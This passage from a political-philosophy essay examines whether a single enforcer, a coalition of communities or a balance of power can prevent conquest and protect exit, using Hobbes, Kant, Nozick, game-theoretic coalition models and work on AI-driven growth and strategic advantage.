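Assadi doesn't supply numbers, but someone who gives each factor a probability of 50% must accept at least a 12.5% chance that competition decides. If the factors are equal, each must be below about 22% for that minimum to fall below 1%. The actual chance may be higher than the minimum, because a world government might exist but not use its power, or might break up after a million years and leave most of the future to its successors.

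A world government is therefore sufficient only in the sense that it would make stopping competition possible. It isn't necessary, since the other conditions could also make this possible. Assadi's example of coordination is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s, its fishers limited the number of licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They policed the system themselves. As an example of defence, Assadi suggests the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, whom the sea protected from farmers until ships improved.

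Neither example comes close to a thousand heavily armed communities. But they show that an advocate of a single enforcer has to prove that communities will be unable to defend themselves separately or restrain one another jointly. Bostrom's black balls are relevant to defence, because walls and oceans are no use if attack is easy and ruinous. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will favour attack or defence in the end.

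Political scientists have since made Hobbes's argument about coordination more precise. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. The weaker country may then prefer to fight immediately, although both would do better if a power above them made the deal binding.

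Technology might provide substitutes for an overwhelming power. Assadi mentions treaties that require countries to deposit money and forfeit it if they cheat, and robots that rival states build together to enforce their agreements. These arrangements could still go wrong. Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament honestly but secretly helped one side cheat. The winning program could mistake an object containing very little fissile material for a real warhead. Formal models of coalitions help to show when such problems are fatal, but the contest alone is a reason not to assume that engineering will make an overwhelming power unnecessary.

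Writers on nuclear weapons have disagreed about this for decades. Jebari and Adler report that James Burnham predicted in 1947 that the bomb would lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire with a monopoly on it. Alexander Wendt, an international relations theorist, argues that a world state is inevitable, partly because nothing less can stop states from opting out of a peaceful order. Daniel Deudney, another theorist, would instead put the weapons under control systems that work only when several separate authorities agree. Jebari and Adler expect that a world state or a close union of states would make human extinction much less likely. If they are right, the danger of extinction doesn't by itself justify a single enforcer.

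### How reliable would a single enforcer have to be?

An example with invented numbers makes the trade-off between Hobbes's foxes and Locke's lion easier to see. Suppose there are 1,000 communities, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance every year of launching an attack that nobody can stop, and one such attack ruins the whole order. The chance that the order survives a year is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000, or about 99%. The chance that it survives a century is about 37%.

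If a single enforcer prevents every attack but has its own yearly chance of failing badly, for example by becoming a tyrant, the order does better with it only if that chance is below about 1%. This threshold is roughly the number of communities multiplied by the danger from each. Each row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Chance of surviving a century without an enforcer | Enforcer's break-even yearly chance of failing badly |
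|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 37% | 1% |
| 100 communities | 90% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 communities | 0.005% | 9.5% |
| Each community is twice as dangerous | 14% | 2% |
| Communities attack all together or not at all | 99.9% | 0.001% |
| The enforcer stops only half of all attacks | 37% | 0.5% |

The case for an enforcer gets stronger as the number of communities grows, which is uncomfortable for anyone who values pluralism for allowing so many experiments. The case is stronger still if individuals can do the damage. With ten billion people, a yearly chance of one in a trillion per person is enough to reach the same 1% threshold.

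The original figures assume that each community's chance of attacking is independent of the others'. If the same events push many communities towards war at once, attacks cluster in a few bad years and the other years are safer. If the average danger from each community stays the same, this clustering raises the chance of survival, so an enforcer can improve it less. The extreme case in the table is unrealistic, but it shows how much clustering can change the result. Fear has the opposite effect if one community's weapons lead its neighbours to build their own, because each of them then becomes more dangerous.

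The assumption that one breach ruins everything matters just as much. The original figures imply about one unstoppable attack per century. If each attack ruined only ten of the 1,000 communities, about 1% would be lost per century on average. An enforcer whose failure ruined all of them would then need a yearly failure rate below about 0.01% to reduce the expected loss. Overwhelming power is therefore much easier to justify against a pathogen that kills everyone than against an army that can take one valley.

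The calculation also assumes that the enforcer's risk of failure is constant, but most of the danger might come at the start, when someone builds it and chooses its goals. On the original figures, a one-off gamble would improve the odds of surviving the century if its chance of disaster were below 63%. Over ten years, that chance would have to be below about 10%. Long horizons favour the enforcer in this version because the small, repeated risk of going without one adds up. Jebari and Adler make a similar point about the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. If that risk stayed constant, it would reach 84% over a thousand years. But the gamble is only one-off if the enforcer's goals stay fixed, a possibility that Assadi takes partly from work by Lukas Finnveden and colleagues on lock-in.

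All these figures rest on the assumption that the two kinds of failure are equally bad. However, rivals, emigration and foreign examples can correct a bad state but not a bad singleton. Bostrom adds that a stagnant state may gradually pick up better technology from abroad, which a singleton can't do. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Someone who thinks this would be worse than a devastating war, from which the survivors might recover, should demand a failure rate well below 1%.

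The comparison is closer when the danger is conquest. A community that took over the rest in an unstoppable attack would become a singleton, with no rivals left to correct it. Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up in advance might share its benefits more fairly than one created by whoever gained a decisive technological lead. Where such a lead is likely, refusing to create an overwhelming power may only mean that the strongest community becomes one.

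## Can communities enforce the rules together, with no one above them?

Communities that fear a strong neighbour could combine against it instead of appointing a ruler. Under coalition enforcement, they police the shared rules themselves and each keeps its own forces. Someone has to notice when a community breaks a rule. The others then have to agree that it was a breach, act together against the offender, and deal with any members who leave the work to everyone else. A single enforcer also has to detect and punish breaches, but it doesn't need many allies to agree and take part.

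### Kant's league

Much like Hobbes, Immanuel Kant thinks in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that states with no common authority live under a constant threat of war, because each is the judge in its own case. Winning a war settles who holds a territory but not who had a right to it, so the loser waits for a pretext to try again. Yet Kant proposes a league of these states rather than a sovereign over them. The league would try to end all wars, whereas a peace treaty ends only one, and its only power over its members would be to protect their freedom.

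He considers a state made up of states a contradiction, because it would have a superior who makes laws and inferiors who obey them, and its many peoples would then become one people. This is a reasonable objection to a world government with general powers, but it is less convincing against an enforcer that makes rules only about conquest and exit, since the peoples under it could stay as different as they liked.

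Kant himself isn't fully convinced by the league. A few paragraphs later, he writes that the only reasonable way out of lawlessness is for states to accept binding public laws, as individuals do, and form a growing state of nations. Because states refuse, he settles for the league as a "negative surrogate" for a world republic, and warns that war could break out again at any time. He hopes the league will grow around one powerful republic, because citizens who must fight and pay for a war are slow to vote for one. Enforced pluralism can't rely on that reluctance, since its members may include monarchies and theocracies.

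Kant's rules would also make exit hard to protect. He forbids states to interfere by force in one another's constitutions, so the league couldn't use force to free people held inside a state. A stranger who arrives peacefully has a right to hospitality, and a state may turn him away only if this wouldn't destroy him. The rules therefore give some protection, but only to people who manage to escape, much as in Kukathas's Federation of Liberty.

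He also denies that states may wage war to punish one another, because punishment requires a superior and an inferior. Locke, by contrast, holds that anyone may punish a breach of natural law where there is no common judge. If Locke is wrong, the members of a coalition can justify a joint war only as defence, which would allow them to fight an invader but not a community that stops its own members from leaving.

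### Deudney's third option

In *Bounding Power* (2007), Daniel Deudney argues that security means avoiding both anarchy, where nobody restrains violence, and hierarchy, where one power restrains everyone else. He thinks Hobbes and his critics have overlooked an alternative he calls "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another. Takashi Inoguchi explains in his 2008 review of the book that some restraints come from circumstances, such as a mountain range or a lack of advanced weapons, and people have to build the others.

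Deudney's main example in *The Philadelphian system* (1995) is the American union between 1787 and 1861. The union had no monopoly on legitimate force, but the states had too little autonomy to count as independent countries. An army that belongs partly to the members is hard for a tyrant to use, but it can also be hard for anyone else to use. Shortly before the union's founding, the Massachusetts militia refused to put down a rebellion of debtors, and the episode increased support for a stronger central government.

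The arrangement lasted about seventy years and ended in civil war. It was terrible at protecting people's freedom to leave, since the Constitution required states to return people who had escaped from slavery in other states. The states had secured one another's cooperation partly by agreeing to this requirement. Their restraint toward one another also did not protect outsiders, and Deudney acknowledges the union's many attacks on Native American peoples.

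Deudney believes that technology has enlarged the area that needs such an order, and that the world now requires a government whose parts restrain one another. This is still a government, so his third option lies between a coalition of equals and a single enforcer. Inoguchi complains that Deudney never makes clear how the world would get there without great violence or a rigid hierarchy, which his theory is supposed to avoid. Even a well-designed union may therefore need a powerful founder.

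### Which communities are worth defending?

A looser coalition would rely on self-interest. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose (1989), in *The Balance of Power*, use game theory to work out when this is enough to keep every member of an anarchic system alive. In the simplest version of their model, each community has a certain amount of power, and any group with more than half the total can defeat the rest. A minimal winning coalition is a group that has more than half but would not if any one member left. A community survives if it belongs to at least one such coalition, because potential allies then have a use for it.

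Suppose the total is 300, so that a group needs more than 150 to win.

| Power of each community | Minimal winning coalitions | Who can be eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80, 30 | Any two of the three largest | The community with 30 |
| 90, 70, 70, 70 | The 90 with any 70, or all three 70s | Nobody |
| Three with 74, six with 13 | All three large ones; two large and one small; or one large and all six small | Nobody |
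| Three with 76, six with 12 | Any two large ones | All six small ones |

In the first row, the community with 30 has no value as an ally. Even with the strongest community it reaches only 130, which is short of half, and any two of the others win without it. For the same reason, it can't gain protection by giving the strongest community everything it has. In the second row, the strongest community needs a partner and the other three need one another, so every community has value as an ally.

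Being useful keeps a community alive, but it may still lose most of what it has. Suppose the community with 90 and one of those with 70 threaten another with 70. The victim can save itself by giving 60 to the strongest community, which then holds exactly 150. The others together also hold 150, so they can't beat it. If it gained any more, it could crush them all, so they have to resist it together from then on. The victim survives with 10. *Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) defines stability, as this literature uses the term, to mean only that all the participants continue to survive. A ban on conquest is also meant to protect what they have.

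The last two rows differ very little. Each large community has grown from 74 to 76 and each small one has shrunk from 13 to 12, perhaps because some people moved to find work. No community has broken a rule, but any two large ones can now win without the others, and the small ones have lost their protection.

A balance of power among large communities can survive the destruction of a small one. Suppose four communities have strengths of 100, 90, 80 and 30. If the strongest conquered the weakest, its strength would grow to 130, which should alarm the other two enough to defend the weakest. But the three large communities could instead take 10 each. They would then have 110, 100 and 90, and any two could still defeat the third. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in much this way in the eighteenth century. This matters because small communities with unusual values are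 the ones that most need enforced pluralism.

Small communities should be a little safer when there are more communities overall. The smallest community is useful whenever some group of the others falls just short of half and would pass it with the small one's help. Four communities can form only a few groups, but twenty can form over a million, so unless a few communities dominate, there will probably be a group that the smallest can push past half. This protection is weak, because the group might consist of eleven communities that detest one another, and the simple model lets any communities ally freely. The book's fuller theory takes account of geography, losses from war and growth in resources, any of which could make a particular alliance impractical.

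### Who would join the fight?

Small communities would be safer if the members treated an attack on any of them as an attack on all. Self-interest can support a rule like this if the members expect to deal with one another for a long time. Let *g* be what an offender gains at once from a breach, *L* what it loses each year that the others punish it, and δ how much it values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If the punishment starts next year and never ends, obeying is at least as good as cheating when

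g ≤ δL / (1 − δ)

Suppose a member would gain 10 by seizing a valley, but would then lose 1 a year because the others would cut off trade. It will leave the valley alone if δ is at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If the others can detect and prove only half of such breaches, δ has to be at least 0.95. So cooperation requires patient members, breaches that others can see, and a punishment that the offender believes will happen.

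The threat of future punishment also works only if the offender will have to face the same neighbours later. A community that destroys everyone who might punish it has no punishment to fear, however much it cares about its future. The threat is better at deterring a community from seizing a valley or building weapons in secret than from launching an attack that would win everything at once. It also does little to deter a regime that expects to collapse soon.

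Communities have to agree on who broke a rule before they can punish anyone. Hobbes thought this required a sovereign, but an arbitrator without an army can sometimes settle the question. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, discuss research on how people settle disputes where no state has power, including models in which third parties punish offenders because they will meet again. If most communities care more about being on the same side than about which side is right, each can use a ruling to predict where the others will stand, and the loser faces them all alone. This works much less well when the loser is powerful, because the communities that depend on it have a reason to find fault with the ruling.

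The members must also supply the forces to punish rule-breakers. Suppose 500 communities must each contribute an equal number of soldiers to free a small one. If one of them keeps its soldiers at home, the force is only 0.2% smaller and will probably still succeed. Every community can reason this way, and if they all do, none sends soldiers. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, because those who obey the original rule still leave its enforcement to others. The members could punish communities that don't contribute, but that also takes effort, so each has the same reason to leave it to others, and someone must then punish those who do.

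Game theorists can stop this regress with a rule that makes refusing to join a punishment a breach. Each community joins because the others would otherwise punish it, and they would do so for the same reason. If everyone believes this, punishment is rarely needed. But the communities must all agree on who the offenders are. A community that refuses to join can say it honestly doubted that any breach took place. If half the members agree with it, the coalition splits in two, and each half believes it is enforcing the rules against the other.

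An easier penalty to impose is to stop defending communities that don't help to defend others. This demands almost nothing of the loyal members and deprives free riders of the protection they were getting for free. But it also shows the next conqueror which communities it can take without a fight, and each one it takes makes it stronger. Skaperdas (2011), an economist, argues more generally that self-government has difficulty surviving because it is bad at providing security. He thinks competition between rulers who own their states is more stable, although their fighting wastes everything that public security would have saved.

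Free riding is probably worst when enforcing the right to leave. A community that conquers its neighbour becomes more dangerous to everyone nearby, so they have a selfish reason to stop it. That reason is missing when a community imprisons its own dissidents, because outsiders are no less safe. Some communities might want to attract skilled people who leave, but admitting them at the border is much easier than invading a distant country to free them.

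A coalition might even encourage communities to control their members more tightly. Econlib's *Kling on Clans* (2013) quotes Arnold Kling's summary of Mark Weiner's book *The Rule of the Clan*. In Weiner's account, societies without a strong state form clans rather than falling into a war of all against all. Clans keep some order, but they pursue feuds, make trade with strangers difficult and sacrifice individual freedom to the group. Weiner concludes that only a strong central state can free people from the clan. The Econlib post finds this conclusion unpersuasive.

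Whether or not Weiner is right about the state, collective punishment gives a clan good reason to watch its members, since all of them may suffer for what one does. Likewise, if the coalition threatened to punish any community where somebody built a pathogen, every sensible government would start searching homes and might hesitate to let people with dangerous knowledge leave.

### Policing by neighbours

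There is good evidence that people can sometimes overcome the free-rider problem without a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. One of her cases was the fishers of Alanya, who rotated their fishing spots. In most of the successful cases, the users watched one another or paid guards who answered to them.

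The rules often let people monitor each other with almost no effort. Where farmers take turns to draw water from a canal, the next in line is already waiting and will notice if the farmer before him takes too long. Other communities paid people to catch offenders. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine. This partly solves the second-order problem, because the person enforcing the rule profits from doing so.

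Ostrom also found that successful groups used graduated sanctions. A first-time offender might pay a trivial fine, and only serious or repeat offenders risked losing their rights. A small penalty shows the offender that others are watching and reassures everyone else that cheating is punished. It also allows for mistakes and for people who cheat in a desperate year. A coalition of communities could copy this for minor breaches, such as soldiers straying over a border or an official delaying someone's exit papers, but conquest would need a much stronger response, even the first time.

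Her cases are also small, each involving between about 50 and 15,000 people within one country. These people mostly depended on the resource and expected their children to depend on it too. They could see the pasture and knew whose cows were on it. Ostrom suggests that larger systems can work in nested layers, with small groups handling local matters and federations handling the rest. Communities might likewise form regional leagues that police their own members and answer to a wider league. But a worldwide coalition has no government above it that could intervene in a violent dispute, as the villages did.

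### When small advantages are decisive

A coalition of rough equals is also vulnerable if small differences in strength grow into large ones. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses "anarchy" for any situation where rivals take and hold resources by their own strength, with no authority over them. Anarchy in this sense can be orderly, as it is in several of Hirshleifer's examples, which include struggles between countries, gang warfare in Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females. But it may break down into hierarchy, or into a formless scramble in which nobody holds anything for long.

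He finds that anarchy lasts only if two conditions hold. Participants must earn enough to stay alive, and extra fighting effort must have strongly diminishing returns. Economists often describe the second condition with a formula for how two sides divide what they are fighting over:

A's share = A^m / (A^m + B^m)

Here *A* and *B* are the two sides' fighting efforts, and *m* is how decisive an advantage is. Suppose A starts 20% stronger, each side always spends the same fraction of its resources on fighting, and the two repeatedly divide all their resources by this formula. After four rounds, A's lead shrinks to about 1% if *m* is 0.5 and stays at 20% if *m* is 1. If *m* is 2, A becomes more than eighteen times as strong as B. Only *m* differs between these cases, so A's much larger lead in the last one doesn't come from either side becoming greedier or more skilful.

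Weak communities can do surprisingly well where advantages are not very decisive. Caruso, in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*, explains what Hirshleifer called the paradox of power, using a model in which *m* is 1 and two sides divide their resources between arms and production, then fight over everything they produce. If one side starts with 200 and the other with 100, each does best by putting 75 into arms. Together they produce 150 and get half each, so the poorer side ends up with as much as the richer one.

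Under this kind of equality, half of all resources go into arms, and the poorer side uses three quarters of what it has on them. If the richer side starts with more than three times as much, the poorer one puts everything into arms and lives on what it can take. A religious order that wanted to farm and pray might keep its independence in such a world but have very little time for either. Kant made a similar complaint about standing armies, which he thought could become a heavier burden than a short war.

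In Skaperdas's more hopeful model, which Caruso also describes, two sides may both choose not to arm if even a large advantage in weapons barely changes the chance of winning. But the model has another peaceful outcome, in which only one side arms and the other accepts a smaller share. A coalition that measured its success by the absence of war would count this as peace, even though one community is at the other's mercy.

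Medieval castles are a case in which strong defences may have helped a coalition. Desierto and Koyama (2026), in *Castles*, argue that private castles strengthened the king's rule, whereas most historians treat them as a sign that he was weak. In their model, a baron pledges land and soldiers to the king in return for a share in controlling the realm. The king could break his promise later, but a baron with a castle can withdraw behind its walls and take back much of what he pledged. The king therefore has a reason to keep his word, and more barons are willing to join him.

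This coalition had a king, so it is only a partial example of enforcement among equals, but it suggests that members will cooperate more readily if each can survive a betrayal. Desierto and Koyama emphasise that a castle made a baron's holdings harder for the king to see as well as to seize. A community with similar defences would be safe from conquest, but no one outside could reach its members to protect their right to leave.

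### What advanced AI changes

Advanced AI could make collective enforcement easier. If AI inspectors monitored every border and weapons factory, the chance of detecting a breach might rise from a half to nearly one, and in the example of the valley, less patient communities would then find it worthwhile to obey. Assadi suggests that reliable lie detection could also help rivals coordinate. Leaders could show they weren't planning an attack, so their neighbours would have less reason to strike first.

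AI might also make promises harder to break. Assadi points out that AI systems could enforce laws, and that it might be possible to keep their goals fixed or reset them if they drifted. Communities could use such systems to send help automatically when one of them was invaded. No community could then save money by withholding help, which would solve much of the free-rider problem. But the communities would have to trust the system's judgement of what counts as an invasion, and they couldn't easily recall it if it made a mistake.

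Better commitments can hold a protective coalition together, but they can also make it safe for a bloc to abandon outsiders. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc, refuse to trade with the other 49 and leave them behind. But 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25, and fear of being in the next group to lose might stop anyone from starting. Davidson notes that the bloc could remove this fear by using AI to commit never to split again.

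The larger danger in his essay is growth. Economies have recently grown at fairly steady rates, and if two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, output can be used to build more of them, which produce more output, so growth may keep accelerating. Suppose two isolated economies start at 100 and 90, and each one's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, with the larger initially growing at 1% a year. They reach 1,000 and about 470 after 90 years, and 10,000 and about 830 after 99. The formula gives infinite output in year 100, so physical limits would have to slow growth before then, but the modest lead has already become overwhelming.

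Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because the countries it leaves behind can trade with one another and grow as a bloc. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to do it. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past half on its own. In the balance-of-power model, half is also the point beyond which no coalition of the others can win. A country that made nearly everything could presumably turn some of its output into weapons, though economic output isn't the same as military power.

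Davidson thinks the best reason to doubt this scenario is that technology spreads. Countries that are behind can copy inventions without repeating the research, and companies want to sell their inventions abroad. A leading country could stay ahead only through a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that secrets will be much easier to keep when AIs do the research, because no humans will know them and no human spies can infiltrate a data centre. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, unless other countries attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

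Both exceptions are kinds of coalition enforcement, and both are hard to justify under enforced pluralism. As Davidson stresses, a country could gain a decisive advantage in this way without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The shared rules forbid conquest but not fast growth. If the others wait for a breach, they may be too weak to respond. If they act earlier, they are punishing a community for its success, and any group of jealous neighbours could use the same excuse. Kant saw an early form of this problem. He thought states would regard a rival's growing treasure as a threat of war, and might attack early if they could find out how large it was.

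A coalition would also have to decide quickly. If the leader's output doubled every year, it would grow eightfold during three years of arguing. A rule agreed in advance might work better, such as one requiring any community above a third of world output to share its technology. This would be much milder than a war and would help the others keep up. But it would also put powerful technology into many more hands, which is dangerous if some of it makes attack easy. Proposals for decentralised active shields, in which many communities run their own automated defences, depend on being able to spread the means of defence without the means of attack.

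A race to claim territory in space could also upset the balance of power. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever took most of the rest would dominate the economy. He doesn't know whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system's resources. If it could, the coalition would have to agree on how to divide those resources before any member grew that large.

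## Would an enforcing coalition turn into a single ruler?

Even a coalition that works might not remain one. If its strongest members absorb the rest, or its joint institutions start giving orders, the communities end up with the ruler they wanted to avoid. Nozick expected something like this to happen in any group of competing protectors, and he based his case for the minimal state on it.

### Nozick's dominant association

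Nozick starts with people who have rights but no government. They first help one another against attackers and later pay agencies to protect them. Sometimes clients of two agencies quarrel, and each agency backs its own client. Nozick considers three outcomes. If one agency regularly wins the fights, the loser's clients switch to it. If each agency wins near its own base, people move or switch agencies until a border separates two territories. If the agencies are evenly matched, they tire of expensive battles and agree to obey a common judge. Many agencies then survive, but they all belong to one federal system of courts.

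Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, notes that Nozick counts both a victorious agency and an allied federation as a single dominant agency for the area. Warren thinks Nozick's argument fails at every step as a justification of the state. It could still be right as a prediction, because a monopoly can emerge even if it violates people's rights along the way.

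One of the two steps the prediction relies on is that the value of protection depends on how strong the protector is compared with its rivals. A car still gets its owner to work when other cars are better, but an agency with the second-best army may lose every battle, so clients leave weak agencies and make them weaker. Communities differ from agencies here, since a monastery won't adopt its neighbour's religion to get better protection. But if members are free to leave, the frightened ones may move to a better-armed community, so free exit could itself help to concentrate force.

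The other step in Nozick's argument is that evenly matched agencies will submit to a common court. This produces a single system only where everyone within reach joins it. When borders form instead, several dominant agencies exist side by side, much like modern states. Nozick's argument therefore explains why a region would have one protector better than it explains why the world would.

### Can agencies that cooperate also collude?

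Economists have argued since the 1990s about a similar prediction for a libertarian proposal to replace police and courts with competing companies. In *The Machinery of Freedom* (1973), David Friedman argued that the companies would usually bargain over disputes, because fighting is expensive. Tyler Cowen replied in *Law as a Public Good* (1992) that the companies would fight if they couldn't cooperate, and if they could, they would form a cartel that taxes everyone like a government.

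Ordinary cartels tend to collapse because a member secretly cuts its prices or a new firm enters the market. In *Rejoinder to David Friedman on the Economics of Anarchy*, Cowen argues that protection is different because agencies need one another's cooperation to stay in business. He doesn't mind shopping at a supermarket that is having a price war with a rival, but he wouldn't hire a protection agency whose decisions the other agencies ignored. The agencies can therefore ruin a price-cutter or a newcomer by jointly refusing to deal with it. They must already be able to do this to agencies that shelter criminals. As the 1992 article puts it, "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly."

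Friedman (1994) answered that agencies need only make contracts in pairs. Powell and Stringham (2009), in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy*, report his comparison with grocery stores and their suppliers, whose separate contracts do not help the industry fix prices. Friedman also expected outlaw agencies to lose their customers without anyone attacking them. Cowen doubts this, because an agency that promised never to hand over guilty clients might attract many customers. He also doesn't think that having many agencies is a safeguard. A country may have many police forces, but he thinks what matters is how many authorities can give a final ruling.

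Bryan Caplan found a gap in Cowen's argument. His *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993) distinguishes self-interested boycotts from altruistic ones. A firm protects itself when it refuses to deal with a known thief, but when it refuses to deal with a price-cutter it gives up a profitable deal for the good of the industry, so somebody has to make it comply. Caplan and Stringham (2003), in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation*, develop this into a distinction between arrangements that enforce themselves and those that don't. In their view, settling disputes is like driving on the same side of the road, where nobody gains by doing the opposite of everyone else, whereas every member of a cartel gains by cheating. They point out that the clearinghouses American banks set up in the nineteenth century checked that members were solvent but never enabled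 them to fix interest rates.

Cowen and Sutter (2005), in *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, concede that a cartel needs more organisation than arbitration does, but deny that arbitration is as simple as choosing which side of the road to drive on. In their model, clients of two agencies have a dispute, and each agency can press its client's claim or back down. Each would most like to press while the other backs down, but would rather back down than fight. The model has two stable outcomes, and in each of them one agency backs down, though not necessarily the one in the wrong. If the agencies expect many more disputes, each also has a reason to fight early to establish that the other will back down in later ones.

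An arbitrator can improve on this by announcing who should back down in each dispute, but the agencies could still ignore the announcement. To make arbitration work, they need procedures for choosing arbitrators, agreeing on rules, admitting members and expelling those who disobey. Those procedures also let them shut out a newcomer, which Cowen and Sutter call Young Guns. If members may not arbitrate with Young Guns, it must either fight over every dispute or keep backing down, and it loses customers either way. A member that makes a separate peace with Young Guns risks expulsion and may lose customers to agencies that stood firm, so, unlike a firm in a price cartel, it may have nothing to gain by cheating.

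In one of their examples, a two-thirds vote can expel an agency, and only one agency lets its clients use drugs. The others can threaten to expel it unless it bans drugs too. This should worry pluralists in particular, because the agency loses the right to live by its own rules even though no one has conquered it.

### What changes when the agencies have armies?

The distinction between the two kinds of boycott is sound, and it defeats Cowen's claim that punishing an outlaw is as hard as punishing a competitor. It is less helpful to communities facing an invasion, because a boycott may not be enough to stop one. Somebody has to send soldiers, which is more like an altruistic boycott because each member can free-ride on the others. The coalition therefore needs some way to punish members who don't contribute, and it could use the same punishment to make them obey on other matters.

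Even boycotts can need organisation. Both sides of the debate cite medieval merchant guilds, which boycotted cities whose princes seized merchants' property. As trade fell, each remaining merchant became more valuable to the prince, until his promise to treat them well was believable. Merchants then had good reason to return before the boycott had deterred him from further seizures. Guilds enforced the boycott by threatening to expel anyone who broke it, and Cowen and Sutter note that the guilds often went on to keep out competitors. The NCAA, which runs American college sport, changed in a similar way. Colleges founded it to limit violence in football, and in 1952 it adopted measures to punish members who paid their players.

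The most damaging cartel that communities could form would probably be an agreement to return one another's runaways. Every government that wants to keep its people would benefit if all the others complied. But each would also be tempted to cheat by admitting skilled workers, so by Caplan and Stringham's reasoning the agreement should be hard to sustain. However, a coalition that can punish members for failing to fight invaders can also punish them for sheltering runaways. The early American union, as described earlier, wrote such an agreement into its constitution.

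Caplan's best reply is that protection agencies would form a weak network, because most crime is local, cases differ too much for a central body to process them cheaply, and agencies have plenty of work that doesn't depend on the network. Much of this applies to communities, which usually quarrel with their neighbours. Two communities can sometimes settle these quarrels even if they hate each other. Powell and Stringham describe how people on the border between England and Scotland dealt with killings and thefts in the sixteenth century. On agreed days of truce, the English warden chose six Scottish jurors to judge English complaints, and the Scottish warden chose six English jurors to judge Scottish ones. Each side had a reason to be fair because the other could retaliate at the next meeting. The wardens were officers of two kings, though, so the arrangement relied on some authority within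 each country.

Agreements between pairs of communities do much less to stop a conqueror who is stronger than any two of them together, or a pathogen made in one place that could kill people everywhere. In those cases every community has a stake in what all the others do, which is the condition Caplan thinks produces a strong network. The dangers that make joint enforcement most necessary therefore also make collusion more likely.

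Cowen and Sutter treat the existence of governments worldwide as evidence that people find it easy to cooperate in coercing others. But those governments have not merged into one. In a 1992 article that Caplan quotes, Cowen concedes that a world government would bring relatively small benefits in dealing with, for example, Americans who murder Canadians. So the historical record supports Cowen's prediction much better within countries than between them. That record would be a weaker guide to the future if cross-border threats became more serious than the occasional murder.

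Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, agrees with Friedman that outlaws would lose customers and with Caplan that the network might be weak. But he thinks even a small chance of severe collusion would put most people off. He proposes competing legal agencies under a central government that only defends the territory and breaks up cartels. This would bring back a single enforcer, and Hanson relies on public opinion to keep it to those two tasks. Peter Leeson and Edward Stringham, whose argument Powell and Stringham summarise, replied to a similar proposal that if opinion can restrain a government, it might restrain the agencies without a government.

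Friedman's pairs of contracts seem good enough for everyday disputes between neighbours, but Cowen and Sutter have the better argument about stopping conquest, because the coalition needs powers that it could easily misuse. Their argument shows that members might jointly oppress outsiders or dissenters, but not that one member would end up ruling the rest, which depends on what the members can do to one another.

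### Why three members can hold together and four cannot

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2008) study that problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and members cannot make binding promises. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate everyone else. Members want first to survive, and then to hold as large a share of the remaining power as possible.

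Suppose the members have nearly equal powers of 100, 101, 102 and so on. Two members can't coexist, because the stronger has just over half the power and eliminates the weaker. Among three members, any two could eliminate the third. But the weaker of the two would then be eliminated by its partner, so it refuses to join. The same is true of every pair, so all three members survive.

Adding a fourth member, with a power of 103, makes the group unstable. Any three of the four have well over half the power and know that a group of three is safe, so they can eliminate the fourth without fearing for themselves. The three weakest eliminate the strongest, because that leaves each of them with the largest possible share. The member with 100, for example, goes from 25% of the total to 33%.

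The same reasoning works for larger groups. A group is stable if no smaller stable group inside it has more than half its power.

| Members at the start | Members left | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | The stronger has just over half |
| 3 | 3 | Any pair would break down, so nobody joins one |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 3 | A stable group of three can have more than half |
| 7 | 7 | Three have too little power, and groups of four to six are unstable |
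| 8 to 14 | 7 | A stable group of seven can have more than half |
| 15 | 15 | Seven have too little power, and groups of eight to 14 are unstable |

Each stable size is one more than double the last, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on. If 1,000 nearly equal communities followed this logic, 511 of them would eliminate the other 489, but a group of 1,023 would eliminate nobody.

These exact numbers are a poor guide to how many communities to have, because the pattern is certain to hold only when members are close in strength. In a group of seven, the strongest member must be less than a third stronger than the weakest. In a group of 511, the gap must be under about 0.4%, which no real collection of communities would satisfy. The model does show that a coalition of members with no loyalty to one another can survive without ending in a single ruler, because each member fears what its fellow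 plotters would do next.

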